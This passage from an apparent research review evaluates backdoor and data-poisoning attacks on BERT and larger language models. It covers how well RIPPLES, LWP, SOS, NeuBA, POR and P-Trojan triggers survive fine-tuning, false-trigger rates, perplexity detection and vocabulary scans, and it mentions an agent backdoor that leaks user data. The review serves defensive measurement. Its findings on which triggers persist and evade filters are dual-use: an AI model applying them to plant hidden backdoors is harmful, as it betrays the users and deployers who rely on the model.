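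BadNet does not fit the pattern, since its rate of 37.0 per cent is three times its SST-2 rate. The experiment also lacks a control that tests a clean model with five and ten triggers. This matters because the target class was "negative", and adding ten nonsense words might make any model more likely to classify a review as negative.

Adding triggers raises the LFR less when a single trigger already achieves a high LFR. Zhang and colleagues inserted one, two or three of their symbols into each text. On Enron, the LFR for spam rose only from 92.5 to 94.1 per cent, and on SST-2 the LFR for the weaker target label rose from 93.1 to 97.3 per cent.

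A trigger can also fail in a long text simply because truncation removes it. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so this can happen if the evaluator inserts the trigger before shortening the text.

### The 2022 benchmark of released classifiers

Cui and colleagues tested six attacks on task-specific models, with the same datasets in both directions. RIPPLES and LWP are familiar. The other four work as follows:

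- LWS replaces words with synonyms that it has learned to use as a trigger.
- TrojanLM adds a sentence, written by a language model, that contains the trigger words.
- SOS adds an ordinary-looking sentence that contains several trigger words.
- EP inserts a rare word and changes only that word's embedding.

The table gives LFRs for sentiment. The last column is the average similarity in meaning between triggered and original SST-2 texts, where 100 means identical.

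| Attack | Poisoned on SST-2, no fine-tuning | IMDb, then SST-2 | SST-2, then IMDb | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 93.2 |
| LWS | 100 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 50.0 |
| TrojanLM | 97.3 | 70.1 | 92.7 | 7.1 |
| SOS | 100 | 93.1 | 10.5 | 71.9 |
| LWP | 90.1 | 90.6 | 61.0 | 89.3 |
| EP | 100 | 100 | 20.2 | 92.3 |

Five of the six attacks did worse after fine-tuning on IMDb, and three nearly failed. Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most backdoors planted with a smaller one.

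The three high scores on IMDb probably overstate the backdoors' effect. Cui and colleagues point out that LWS and TrojanLM change the text so much that some of the flipped predictions may be reasonable for the changed review. The LWP model's clean accuracy on IMDb was only 85.6 per cent, compared with at least 92.0 per cent for the others. If its errors were spread evenly over both classes, it would misclassify about 14 per cent of each even without a trigger.

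The same team's toxicity results do not support the explanation based on dataset size. Their OffensEval training set has 11,915 tweets, about twice as many as the 5,823 in HSOL.

| Attack | OffensEval, then HSOL | HSOL, then OffensEval |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 3.9 | 100 |
| LWS | 92.4 | 97.4 |
| TrojanLM | 60.3 | 97.3 |
| SOS | 100 | 100 |
| LWP | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| EP | 100 | 100 |

Only LWP lost more on the larger dataset. The RIPPLES backdoor was absent on the smaller one, where its 3.9 per cent is below the 7.8 per cent that the team measured for rare-word triggers after removing all the poisoned data. The RIPPLES run on OffensEval may have gone wrong and never planted a proper backdoor. Measuring the LFR before fine-tuning would confirm this or rule it out. Another possible reason is that HSOL's swear words contain the same word pieces as the triggers, so fine-tuning changed the triggers'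 embeddings. This is less likely, because EP uses the same kind of trigger words, stores its whole backdoor in their embeddings, and kept 100 per cent.

### Size, length or number of updates

IMDb has more training texts, longer texts and more updates per pass than Cui and colleagues' version of SST-2, so their sentiment test alone can't separate the effects of these three differences, though comparing it with the other tests helps. The rows for Li and colleagues include only models poisoned on one dataset and fine-tuned on the other.

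| Test | Backdoor weaker after fine-tuning on | More training texts? | Longer texts? | More updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, sentiment, five of six attacks | IMDb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, sentiment | IMDb | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, spam | Enron | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues, toxicity, RIPPLES and TrojanLM | HSOL | No | No | No |

The second row assumes that Li and colleagues used the GLUE version of SST-2, which is consistent with their average text length of 10 words. That version gives about 6,300 updates, compared with 2,300 for IMDb. No single explanation fits all four tests.

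For sentiment, the best explanation is that a backdoor learned from short sentences responds weakly to one trigger in a long review. Li and colleagues' LWP results come close to isolating this effect. Two of their checkpoints had the same IMDb fine-tuning and the same kind of test, and differed only in their poisoning data. The one poisoned on IMDb kept 44.0 per cent, and the one poisoned on SST-2 kept 15.0 per cent.

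Two other results support this. *RAP* (2021), which introduces a method for detecting triggered inputs, fine-tuned RIPPLES checkpoints on IMDb after poisoning them on Yelp or Amazon reviews. With two trigger words per review, attack success was over 90 per cent. Fine-tuning on IMDb therefore does not always erase the RIPPLES backdoor. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their own SST-2-poisoned RIPPLES checkpoints on IMDb, the trigger still worked but needed about four copies per review on average. An evaluator who inserts one copy would record most of those reviews as failed attacks.

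The number of updates is a weaker explanation for RIPPLES. In Cui and colleagues' test, the RIPPLES model went through about 11,000 updates on IMDb, or 28,000 if the three listed warm-up passes were in addition to the two training passes. The backdoor in Kurita and colleagues' checkpoint survived about 25,000 updates at the same learning rate. The two cases are not quite comparable, because Kurita and colleagues' checkpoint had already learned the user's data, so fine-tuning would be expected to change it less.

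Text length clearly doesn't explain the spam results, since every attack did better on Ling-Spam than on Enron even though Ling-Spam messages are twice as long. Dataset size and the number of updates remain plausible explanations, along with whatever else makes Enron difficult.

Comparisons between attacks in the 2022 benchmark are less reliable than comparisons between datasets, because Cui and colleagues tried to follow each attack's original paper and so used different fine-tuning settings. For four attacks, they fine-tuned in batches of 4 at a learning rate of 0.00002. For LWP, they used batches of 32 at five times that rate. For LWS, they used batches of 32 at the same rate as the first four, with between a fifth and a third as many updates, so lighter fine-tuning might explain part of its good result on IMDb.

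Cui and colleagues tested LWP with word pairs at the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as Li and colleagues, but got 90.6 per cent instead of 42.0 on SST-2 and 61.0 instead of 13.8 on IMDb. Dataset size could explain the gap on SST-2, where the shorter version gives a tenth as many updates, but not the gap on IMDb, where the two teams' versions are nearly the same size.

### How much clean training

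More clean training weakens some backdoors in newer and larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) implanted a backdoor that makes a model switch languages, then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training, and found that this can reduce attack success. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested a coding agent with a backdoor that makes it upload a file. After the main round of fine-tuning, extra clean updates at a fixed learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of eight reduced the remaining attack success, but training for longer on the same examples did not eliminate the backdoor.

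Papers on defences often give the defender much less than a full clean dataset. *Fine-mixing* (2022) gives the defender 64 examples, or two batches of 32. *MBTSAD* (2025), which still tests BadNet, LWP and EP on BERT with SST-2 and IMDb, gives the defender a fifth of the clean training set. "Fine-tuning" in such a paper is therefore a much easier test for a backdoor to survive than three passes over a full dataset.

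### Fine-tuning twice on the same data

Many of the highest LFRs come from the full data knowledge setting. Cui and colleagues object that nobody would realistically fine-tune a model twice on the same data, and they used a different dataset for each stage.

Kurita and colleagues included this case partly as an upper bound on the attack. They also argue that users should not rely on keeping the data secret, because an attacker may be able to scrape similar data.

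That argument shows that an attacker could have the data, but not why a user would train on the same data again. A user who downloads a finished SST-2 classifier has no need to retrain it on SST-2. The case is realistic mainly when the attacker passes the checkpoint off as plain BERT, so the user doesn't know it has already been fine-tuned.

The upper bound holds most of the time. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, poisoned larger models on either IMDb or SST-2, then fine-tuned all the weights on SST-2. They added triggers only to texts that already had the target label. Every attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time at the poisoning stage. These are the LFRs after fine-tuning:

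| Model | Trigger | Poisoned on IMDb | Poisoned on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Rare word | 77.6 | 45.8 |
| | Inserted sentence | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| | Sentence structure | 67.9 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | Rare word | 13.8 | 44.7 |
| | Inserted sentence | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 58.5 | 79.2 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Rare word | 33.7 | 36.0 |
| | Inserted sentence | 14.2 | 99.7 |
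| | Sentence structure | 47.2 | 92.3 |

The attacker did better with the user's own data than with proxy data in eight of nine cases, sometimes by a huge margin. For LLaMA with an inserted sentence, the attack was almost perfect with the user's data and nearly useless with the proxy. The exception was the rare word in BERT-large, where the proxy did better by 32 points. The results with full data knowledge therefore approximate the attacker's best case but are not a strict upper bound.

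*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* treats the same situation as the worst case for the attacker, because a user would choose clean examples of the poisoned task to clean up a suspicious model. Its results for simple triggers support that view. The attacker poisoned three small generative models on SST-2 so that the trigger made them refuse to answer, and the user then fine-tuned them for three passes over 5,000 clean examples. BadNet's success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 87 to 4 per cent in the 1-billion model, and from 46 to 0 per cent in the 1.5-billion model. In 2020, BadNet had kept a 100 per cent success rate on BERT under full data knowledge.

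The study's own attack, P-Trojan, kept 100 per cent in all three models. Like RIPPLe, it aims to stop clean training from working against the backdoor, but it searches for a suitable trigger instead of adding a penalty. The researchers measured how closely the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task aligned, where 1 is a perfect match. BadNet's trigger scored 0.20 and P-Trojan's scored 0.60.

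A third attack in the study suggests that this alignment is what matters. Its trigger also came from a search, but that search looked only for words that made the backdoor easy to learn. The attack started at 100 per cent in every model and ended at 91, 77 and 4 per cent, in order of model size. The study does not vary the learning rate, so P-Trojan has not been tested against the change that most weakened the 2020 attacks.

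## False triggers and triggers that are easy to find

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning can still be detected. Ordinary text may activate it, causing strange errors that users notice, or the trigger may look so odd that a simple filter catches it. LFR and clean accuracy measure neither problem. Yang and colleagues proposed a measure for each in their 2021 paper on stealthiness, and found that the two common kinds of trigger each failed one of the tests.

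### The false-trigger rate

A false trigger is text that resembles the trigger without being the trigger. Its false-trigger rate (FTR) is the LFR that it causes:

FTR(S) = (texts outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class when S is in them) ÷ (all texts outside the target class with S in them)

Yang and colleagues measure this rate by inserting the phrase S into every test text outside the target class, rather than by finding texts that already contain it. They do this for two reasons. Even an everyday phrase may occur in too few test texts to give an accurate rate. Different phrases also occur in different texts, so comparing two phrases would partly mean comparing two sets of texts.

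Even a large test set can contain too few examples of a phrase to measure its effect precisely. IMDb has about 12,500 negative test reviews. If a phrase occurs in one of every 200, only about 63 reviews contain it, and the margin of error at a rate of 64 per cent is 12 points either way. Inserting the phrase into all 12,500 reviews reduces the margin to less than one point.

A trigger's FTR is the average over fragments of the trigger that people might really write. Yang and colleagues use five fragments per trigger. The test script in the paper's code repository, lancopku's *SOS*, accepts both the trigger and its false triggers, so calculating the FTR takes an evaluator almost no extra work.

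Their main example is a sentence about going to the cinema, which they used to plant a backdoor in a BERT classifier of IMDb reviews. These are the shares of negative reviews that each inserted text flipped:

| Inserted text | Words | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend (the trigger) | 14 | 6.21% | 95.97% |
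| I have watched this movie with my friends | 8 | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 7 | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | 8 | – | 80.31% |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 9 | 5.77% | 39.59% |
| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 10 | – | 12.31% |

The attacker chose a trigger sentence that hardly anyone would write, but a phrase that could appear in any film review activates the backdoor almost as well. Yang and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the summary vector. In the last layer, nearly all the weight fell on the trigger sentence. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger's words are present.

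Word count alone can't explain the rates, because the longest fragment has the lowest rate. The model seems to have learned to respond to some parts of the sentence and ignore others. The Amazon results show this more clearly. The trigger was a sentence about buying something from a store with friends last weekend. The two fragments that included "last weekend" flipped at least 99.5 per cent of negative reviews, while the three that left it out flipped between 6.8 and 45.2 per cent. In effect the trigger was "last weekend", which is far more common than the full sentence.

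The average FTR does not show this spread. For the cinema sentence it was 63.85 per cent, but the five rates it averages range from 12 to 94. To check whether five fragments were enough, Yang and colleagues also tried three, seven and nine, and got averages of 75.55, 66.01 and 64.43. The average is therefore fairly stable from five fragments upwards, but it gives common and rare phrases the same weight. The highest rate for any common phrase would better indicate how soon users will notice.

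### Why clean accuracy misses it

Suppose one in every 200 negative reviews contains a false trigger with an FTR of 63.85 per cent. Among 10,000 negative reviews, 50 contain one, and the backdoored model labels about 32 of those positive. A clean model would get about three of the 50 wrong, so the backdoor adds about 29 errors.

If the test set also has 10,000 positive reviews, 29 errors lower accuracy by 0.15 points. The margin of error for an accuracy of 93.4 per cent on 20,000 reviews is 0.34 points, so nobody could tell this loss from chance. In Yang and colleagues' test, the backdoored model scored 93.41 per cent and the clean one 93.46. Yet a negative review that contains one of these phrases has a better than even chance of getting the wrong label.

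### Finding a trigger by perplexity

A word such as "cf" has the opposite weakness. Hardly anyone will type it by accident, but it stands out. A defence called ONION uses perplexity to find such words. If a language model gives the m words of a text T the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, each based on the words before it, then:

PPL(T) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

Fluent text has low perplexity. The defender calculates the perplexity of the whole text, then recalculates it with each word removed in turn. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) defines a word's suspicion score as the perplexity with the word minus the perplexity without it. A high score means the text is more fluent without the word. The language model doesn't have to be large. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) reports using the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

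Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple language model that predicts each word only from the word before it. If w is the removed word and a and b are its neighbours, their bound is, to a very close approximation:

PPL(T without w) ≤ [f(w) ÷ f(a, b)]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

Here f(w) is the frequency of w in the model's training text, and f(a, b) is the frequency of a directly followed by b. Perplexity must therefore fall whenever f(w) × PPL(T) is smaller than f(a, b). A nonsense word inserted into a common phrase easily meets this condition because f(w) is tiny. Because of the exponent 1/(m−1), the guaranteed fall shrinks as the text gets longer, so a fixed cut-off that works for tweets may miss the same word in a long review.

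ONION needs such a cut-off, which the defender has to tune on suitable data. Yang and colleagues avoid this by ranking the words within each text and flagging the 10% of words whose removal gives the lowest perplexity. Their detection rate is the share of triggered texts in which the flagged words include the trigger.

The detection rate makes detection look less disruptive than it is, because it does not count the ordinary words that the rule flags. The rule flags a tenth of the words in every text, including texts without a trigger, so a defender who deletes the flagged words would remove about 23 words from an average IMDb review.

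### Three kinds of trigger on five datasets

Yang and colleagues compared three attacks on models that were not fine-tuned afterwards. The rare-word attack used one of the five words from the 2020 experiment, and the results are averages over all five. The sentence attack used a full sentence, such as the cinema one.

The third attack, SOS, is the paper's own and requires a combination of three ordinary words. For IMDb these are "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The attacker inserts all three into some training texts and gives those texts the target label. The attacker inserts only two of the three into other texts and keeps their original labels, which teaches the model not to respond to part of the combination. Training changes only the embeddings of the three words. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a natural sentence that contains all three.

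All three attacks had LFRs of at least 95.66 per cent on every dataset, and clean scores within about 0.6 points of the clean model's. By the two usual measures they are equally good. The new measures separate them (all figures are percentages):

| Dataset | FTR, sentence | FTR, combination | Detected, rare word | Detected, sentence | Detected, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 63.85 | 8.35 | 99.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
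| Amazon | 55.23 | 4.11 | 99.48 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | 72.02 | 5.50 | 98.28 | 0.01 | 6.68 |
| Founta Twitter set | 88.00 | 8.89 | 69.60 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Jigsaw | 99.23 | 10.27 | 70.36 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Perplexity finds nearly every rare-word trigger in reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates on toxic posts to swear words, which are also rare and can be flagged instead of the trigger. The lower rate on tweets may have a simpler cause, because flagging a tenth of a 17-word tweet covers only one or two words. But Jigsaw comments are nearly as long as Amazon reviews, and detection was still 29 points lower on them, which supports Yang and colleagues' explanation.

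The sentence attack's detection rates are much weaker evidence because they are based on a different rule, which counts a detection only if the filter flags more than half of the trigger sentence's words. The trigger for tweets has ten words, so the filter must flag at least six. But it flags only two or three of the roughly 27 words in an average tweet with the trigger inserted. The rule therefore nearly guarantees the rate of 0.00 per cent, whatever the perplexities were.

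Yang and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that the backdoor stops working once more than half of the trigger sentence is gone. Their results on the toxicity datasets contradict this, because "Here are my thoughts", which is only four of the trigger's ten words, flipped more than 99 per cent of toxic texts.

The detection test was stricter for SOS because flagging any one of its three words counted as a detection, so its low detection rates are more convincing. Its FTR on IMDb is also close to the clean model's 6 or 7 per cent for the cinema fragments.

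But the FTR of SOS leaves out innocent text that happens to contain all three trigger words, because by definition those words are the true trigger. This is the innocent text most likely to set off the backdoor. None of the five false triggers for IMDb contains all three words. When Yang and colleagues inserted other sentences that did, such as one about going to the cinema with friends last weekend, between 95.70 and 95.80 per cent of negative reviews flipped. They present this as an advantage, because the attacker can vary the wording. However, a customer who happens to mention friends, a cinema and a weekend anywhere in a bad review will probably set off the backdoor too. Searching the IMDb reviews for texts with all three words would show how often this happens.

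Perplexity filtering still gives mixed results on newer models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports tests of ONION against several attacks on large language models. After filtering on a news-topic dataset, one attack worked on 26 to 50 per cent of triggered texts, depending on the model, while another still worked on all of them.

### After clean fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the poisoned models on a different clean dataset, using the default settings from the 2020 experiment. In cells with two figures, the first is the LFR and the second is the FTR.

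| Poisoned on | Fine-tuned on | Rare word | Sentence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDb | 95.65 | 96.06 / 48.62 | 94.23 / 8.01 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 96.15 | 96.01 / 71.67 | 40.21 / 9.16 |
| Jigsaw | Founta Twitter set | 34.39 | 99.97 / 88.09 | 99.94 / 8.90 |

Seven of the nine backdoors remained almost intact after clean fine-tuning. False triggers also still activated the sentence backdoors, so clean fine-tuning did not train the models to respond only to the full sentence. Detection rates for the rare words didn't change, because the perplexity filter uses only the text, not the classifier.

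Yang and colleagues think the rare-word triggers failed on tweets because they share word pieces, and so embeddings, with some swear words.

The 2020 results neither confirm nor refute this. Kurita and colleagues' BadNet attack, also poisoned on Jigsaw, kept an LFR of 74.2 per cent on OffensEval with the same five words. That may not be strong evidence that rare words can survive on toxic tweets, because the attack inserted three triggers per tweet. If one trigger works 34.39 per cent of the time and three triggers act independently, at least one of them works 1 − 0.6561³ = 72 per cent of the time. The two experiments may therefore have found backdoors of about the same strength.

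Two other facts count against the explanation. BERT keeps separate embeddings for a piece that begins a word and for the same letters later in a word, so only words that begin with the trigger's letters would affect the trigger. The "mb" in "dumb" would not affect the trigger "mb". EP relies entirely on such embeddings and should have failed first if the explanation were right, but it survived on both toxicity datasets in the 2022 benchmark. The benchmark did not use the same tweets, so the question isn't settled.

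The 34.39 per cent is an average over five words, so it would be easy to check whether word pieces are the cause by looking at the rate for each word. If they are, the words that occur most often as pieces in the tweets should have the lowest rates, and those that never occur as pieces should have survived.

Yang and colleagues argue that SOS fails after poisoning on Yelp because a large model memorises a fixed sentence more easily than several independent words, and because Yelp has fewer film reviews than Amazon, which makes it less similar to IMDb.

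The first reason can't be enough, since SOS kept 94 per cent or more in the other two tests. In the LWP experiments, two-word triggers even outlasted single-word triggers on spam. The comparison also mixes two differences, because the sentence attack trained the whole model and SOS trained only three embeddings.

The second reason, distance between datasets, fits the Amazon and Yelp results for SOS. But the rare-word and sentence triggers both survived the same move from Yelp to IMDb, so distance would have to hurt only SOS. It did not hurt SOS between Jigsaw and the Founta set, which also differ considerably.

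The choice of words may also explain the difference between the datasets. The trigger was "food", "friends" and "weekend" for Yelp and "store", "friends" and "weekend" for Amazon. Poisoning Yelp with the Amazon words would show whether the words or the reviews caused the difference. Until someone does this, 40.21 per cent is a result for only one combination of words and a weak basis for any general claim about combinations.

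### Testing every word in the vocabulary

A user who suspects that a checkpoint has a backdoor could search for the trigger. Kurita and colleagues inserted every word in the vocabulary into a sample of texts, calculated each word's LFR, and plotted it against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. Some ordinary words also flip labels, as "excellent" might in a negative review, but a trigger stands out because it is rare and has a very high LFR.

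In scans of models whose attacker had full data knowledge, the five triggers formed a cluster well away from the other rare words on SST-2 and OffensEval. The separation was less clear on Enron because the backdoor was weaker.

The scan is in effect an FTR measurement for every single word, since any word with a high LFR that is not a trigger is a false trigger. Kurita and colleagues do not report how many there were. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, expect a considerable number, because harmless words can share word pieces with a trigger. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who built LWP.)

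They also call the scan too slow to be practical. It takes 3 million predictions to test each of BERT's 30,000 vocabulary entries on 100 texts. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction, so the scan takes about five times as much as training for three passes over the GLUE version of SST-2. For a model of BERT's size, the scan would run for hours, which a company with reason for suspicion could accept.

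A worse problem is that the scan tests only one word at a time. BERT's vocabulary allows about 450 million pairs, so testing them all would take 15,000 times as long. The scan would miss an SOS backdoor, because SOS trains the model to ignore incomplete combinations of trigger words. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that detecting triggers of several words would need better methods.

*WeDef* (2022), which uses the scan as a baseline for its own defence, counts a word as a trigger if the word's LFR on 100 clean texts is above 90 per cent. This cut-off would miss many backdoors that fine-tuning has weakened but not removed, such as RIPPLES on SST-2 at the higher learning rate. Comparing each word's LFR with its LFR in a clean model would work better than a fixed cut-off.

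### Company names as triggers

Rare nonsense words are convenient for experiments, but an attacker might want a backdoor that responds to words people already use. Kurita and colleagues used RIPPLES, with full data knowledge, to make a sentiment classifier label any sentence as positive if it named one of five technology companies (Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia). After fine-tuning on SST-2, the LFR was 100 per cent and clean accuracy was 92 per cent.

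They did not measure false activations. Sentences from film reviews almost never mention Splunk or Atlassian, so clean accuracy measures how the model treats text without the trigger names, but not whether similar words also activate the backdoor. Useful false triggers to test would be the names of similar companies, or words that share a piece with one of the five trigger names.

A false activation is also harder to define when the trigger is a company name. An attacker who uses "cf" wants the backdoor to activate only when they insert the trigger, while an attacker who uses a company name wants it to activate on other people's text. If a complaint about Airbnb is classified as positive, the attack has succeeded. If a hotel review that mentions Airbnb in passing is classified as positive, that is an accident, even though the trigger is the same.

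This makes the attack easier to discover where it would be most useful. An analyst tracking opinion about Nvidia would find no negative comments, and reading a few of the texts would expose the problem.

### Counting activations on ordinary queries

Instead of inserting false triggers, evaluators can give the model ordinary text and count how often the backdoor fires. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, did this with 5,000 general queries per model, using backdoored assistants of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the assistant send stored user data to the attacker when a question contains certain subject words, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" for people who stream video.

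| Words in the trigger | Activations on general queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the FTRs of 55 to 99 per cent for sentence triggers, although they look far better. An FTR is the chance of a flip when the false trigger is present, while a count on ordinary queries also depends on how often anything like the trigger turns up. In the worked example above, an FTR of 63.85 per cent came to 29 extra errors in 10,000 reviews, or 0.29 per cent. By Zhang and Pei's method, that sentence backdoor would look about as discreet as one of their two-word triggers.

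The FTR does not account for how often people write a phrase. A phrase with a rate of 99 per cent does no harm if nobody writes it. The model may also respond differently when a phrase occurs naturally than when it is inserted into someone else's review as part of a stock sentence.

The count depends on whose queries the evaluator uses. Zhang and Pei chose trigger words that were at least ten times as frequent in their own subject as on the general web, so general queries would seldom contain them, but people who download an assistant for video streamers will mostly ask about streaming. A more demanding test would use streaming questions that contain part of a trigger, such as "OBS" without "Twitch". The count also doesn't show whether the activations came from queries that contained the whole trigger or from queries that only resembled it.

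Rare false activations are also hard to measure. A rate of 0.1 per cent means about five activations in 5,000 queries, and a model with none in that sample could still have a true rate of 0.06 per cent, or 600 per million queries. An evaluator could combine the methods by inserting likely false triggers to measure their FTRs, then counting how often each occurs in text from the intended users. Zhang and Pei tested models as the attacker released them, so their figures do not show how further training would affect false activations.

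### Which kind of stealth

Yang and colleagues describe SOS as stealthy because perplexity checks rarely detect it and fragments of its trigger rarely set it off. Neither test examines the model's internals. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, the October 2026 measurement study, recommends that researchers state whether they looked at the input, the model's internal representations or its weights, and that they support any claim of general stealth with at least one measurement from each. None of the ten attacks it studied left the smallest traces in all three places, and attacks with less visible triggers tended to leave larger traces in the weights. The study covers only image classifiers, and its measures of visible distortion don't apply to text, but its reason for measuring in all three places probably does.

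Similarly, SOS uses trigger words that fit naturally into a sentence, but when all three are present, the attention in the model's last layer concentrates on just one of them, "friends" in the example that Yang and colleagues plot. They suggest that a defender could look for this. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* indicates by its title that defenders could also search the weights. One trigger in that study is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which a tester without access to the weights would find only by guessing it.

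## Tests on tasks with more classes or structured outputs

Nearly all the rates so far come from classifiers with two labels, where any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. For example, a spam filter that misclassifies a spam email lets it through. A classifier that sorts news stories into four topics can misclassify a sports story in three ways, only one of which is the attacker's target. Some tasks have no single class to flip, because the output is a label for every word or a passage of text. Fewer studies test backdoors on such tasks, and their results disagree.

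### Why two classes favour the attacker

If a trigger only makes the model choose at random among k equally likely classes, the model picks the target class 1/k of the time. This gives an LFR of 50 per cent with two classes and 25 per cent with four. An LFR of 50 per cent on a two-class sentiment task may therefore mean only that the trigger made the predictions random.

More classes also cause trouble for an attacker who doesn't know the task in advance. The output layer that the user trains later determines which class a task-agnostic trigger's summary vector falls in, so the attacker plants several triggers and hopes that one of them lands on a useful class. If each of n triggers lands on one of k classes at random, the chance that at least one hits a given class is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For the six triggers in NeuBA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, this gives:

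| Classes | LFR from pure guessing | At least one of six triggers hits a given class | Six triggers cover every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 91.2% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 82.2% | 38.1% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 50.7% | 0% |

The last two columns assume that each trigger survives fine-tuning and always leads to a single class, which is equally likely to be any of the classes and is independent of the other triggers' classes. None of this is guaranteed. For example, an output layer trained mostly on legitimate mail may classify most unfamiliar vectors as "not spam".

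An attacker can also choose the vectors so that the classes they produce are not independent. Shen and colleagues' POR attack, named for the "predefined output representation" it gives each trigger, uses pairs of opposite vectors. With two classes, the difference between the class scores for a vector v is w·v + b, where w and b come from the user's output layer. For −v, the difference is −w·v + b. These differences have opposite signs when w·v is larger in magnitude than b, so the pair covers both classes. Two random triggers would do so only half the time. Each vector produces only one class, so a single pair can't cover a task with four classes.

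The tests on tasks with more classes used two arrangements of trigger vectors. POR-1 divides the 768 numbers of the summary vector into eight blocks. The first trigger's vector is −1 throughout, and each further trigger switches one more block to +1, which gives nine triggers. POR-2 uses three blocks and every combination of signs, which gives eight triggers. The table shows the average share of classes that at least one trigger reached, next to the share that the formula above predicts if triggers landed on classes at random.

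| Dataset | Classes | POR-1 | Random, same number | POR-2 | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 4 | 75% | 92.5% | 95% | 90.0% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 90% | 90.0% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 61.0% |
| YouTube, about twice the triggers | 9 | 58% | 86.5% | 82% | 84.8% |

POR-1 does clearly worse than chance, probably because neighbouring vectors differ in only one block and tend to fall in the same class. POR-2, which spreads the vectors out, does better than POR-1 but only about as well as chance. Its 95 per cent on AG's News comes from ten runs with four classes each, so its lead over the random figure is two classes out of 40.

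To find a trigger's class, the evaluator gives the fine-tuned model the trigger by itself and records the prediction. Unlike LFRs, the resulting coverage scores don't show whether a trigger can override a whole news story. A clean model would also assign some class to each bare trigger and so have a coverage score, but the team does not report one.

### Scoring a backdoor without a fixed target

A task-agnostic backdoor is easy to see before fine-tuning. *Patronus* gives cosine similarities between summary vectors in a BERT model with a POR backdoor, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Texts with and without a trigger scored only 0.08. Different texts containing a trigger scored 0.99 with each other, so the trigger replaces nearly all the information about the text that the vector would otherwise contain. In a clean model, adding the trigger hardly changed the vector, with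 a score of 0.97.

After fine-tuning, the evaluator has to determine which class each trigger makes the model predict, and studies do this differently. Zhang and colleagues calculate a success rate for each class and report the result for the best of the six triggers. *UOR* plants three triggers when it compares its attack with task-specific ones, and takes the highest rate among those that produce label 0. Cui and colleagues average over all the triggers that produce the chosen class. Shen and colleagues usually count how many copies of a trigger it takes to change a prediction. When they retested the NeuBA model that Zhang and colleagues had released, they also measured success rates with one copy, and they planted the same six symbols with POR for comparison.

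| Trigger | Released NeuBA model | POR |
|---|---|---|
| ≈ | 24.4% | 96.0% |
| ≡ | 98.7% | 59.8% |
| ∈ | 29.8% | 61.2% |
| ⊆ | 7.6% | 63.7% |
| ⊕ | 6.5% | 90.4% |
| ⊗ | 18.7% | 98.7% |
| Average | 31.0% | 78.3% |
| Best | 98.7% | 98.7% |

POR's best trigger works as often as NeuBA's best, but on average POR's triggers work two and a half times as often as NeuBA's. Reporting only the best trigger for each attack would hide that five of NeuBA's six triggers mostly failed.

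The best trigger still matters because an attacker can find it by sending test messages, but they have to repeat the search for every classifier. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* also tested the released NeuBA model, and the best trigger was "∈" on SST-2, with a 100 per cent success rate, and "≈" on IMDb, with 96.07 per cent. Neither symbol reached 30 per cent in Shen and colleagues' test. An attacker who had to pick a symbol in advance would do about as well as the average trigger.

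Trying more triggers also raises the best score without making the backdoor more durable. If each trigger had a one-in-six chance of surviving fine-tuning, at least one of six would survive in 66.5 per cent of classifiers. In a fair test, researchers would choose the trigger on one set of texts, measure it on another, and report the average score across triggers and the number tried. They would also run the same search on a clean model, since the best of six harmless symbols will flip more labels than a typical one.

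Leaving out failed attacks also makes backdoors look more successful than they are. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* omits another task-agnostic attack, BadPre, from its IMDb results because none of the triggers reached a high success rate. This is reasonable in a study of defences, which needs working attacks, but a reader who collected attack rates from it would see only the successes.

### The 2022 test of released models

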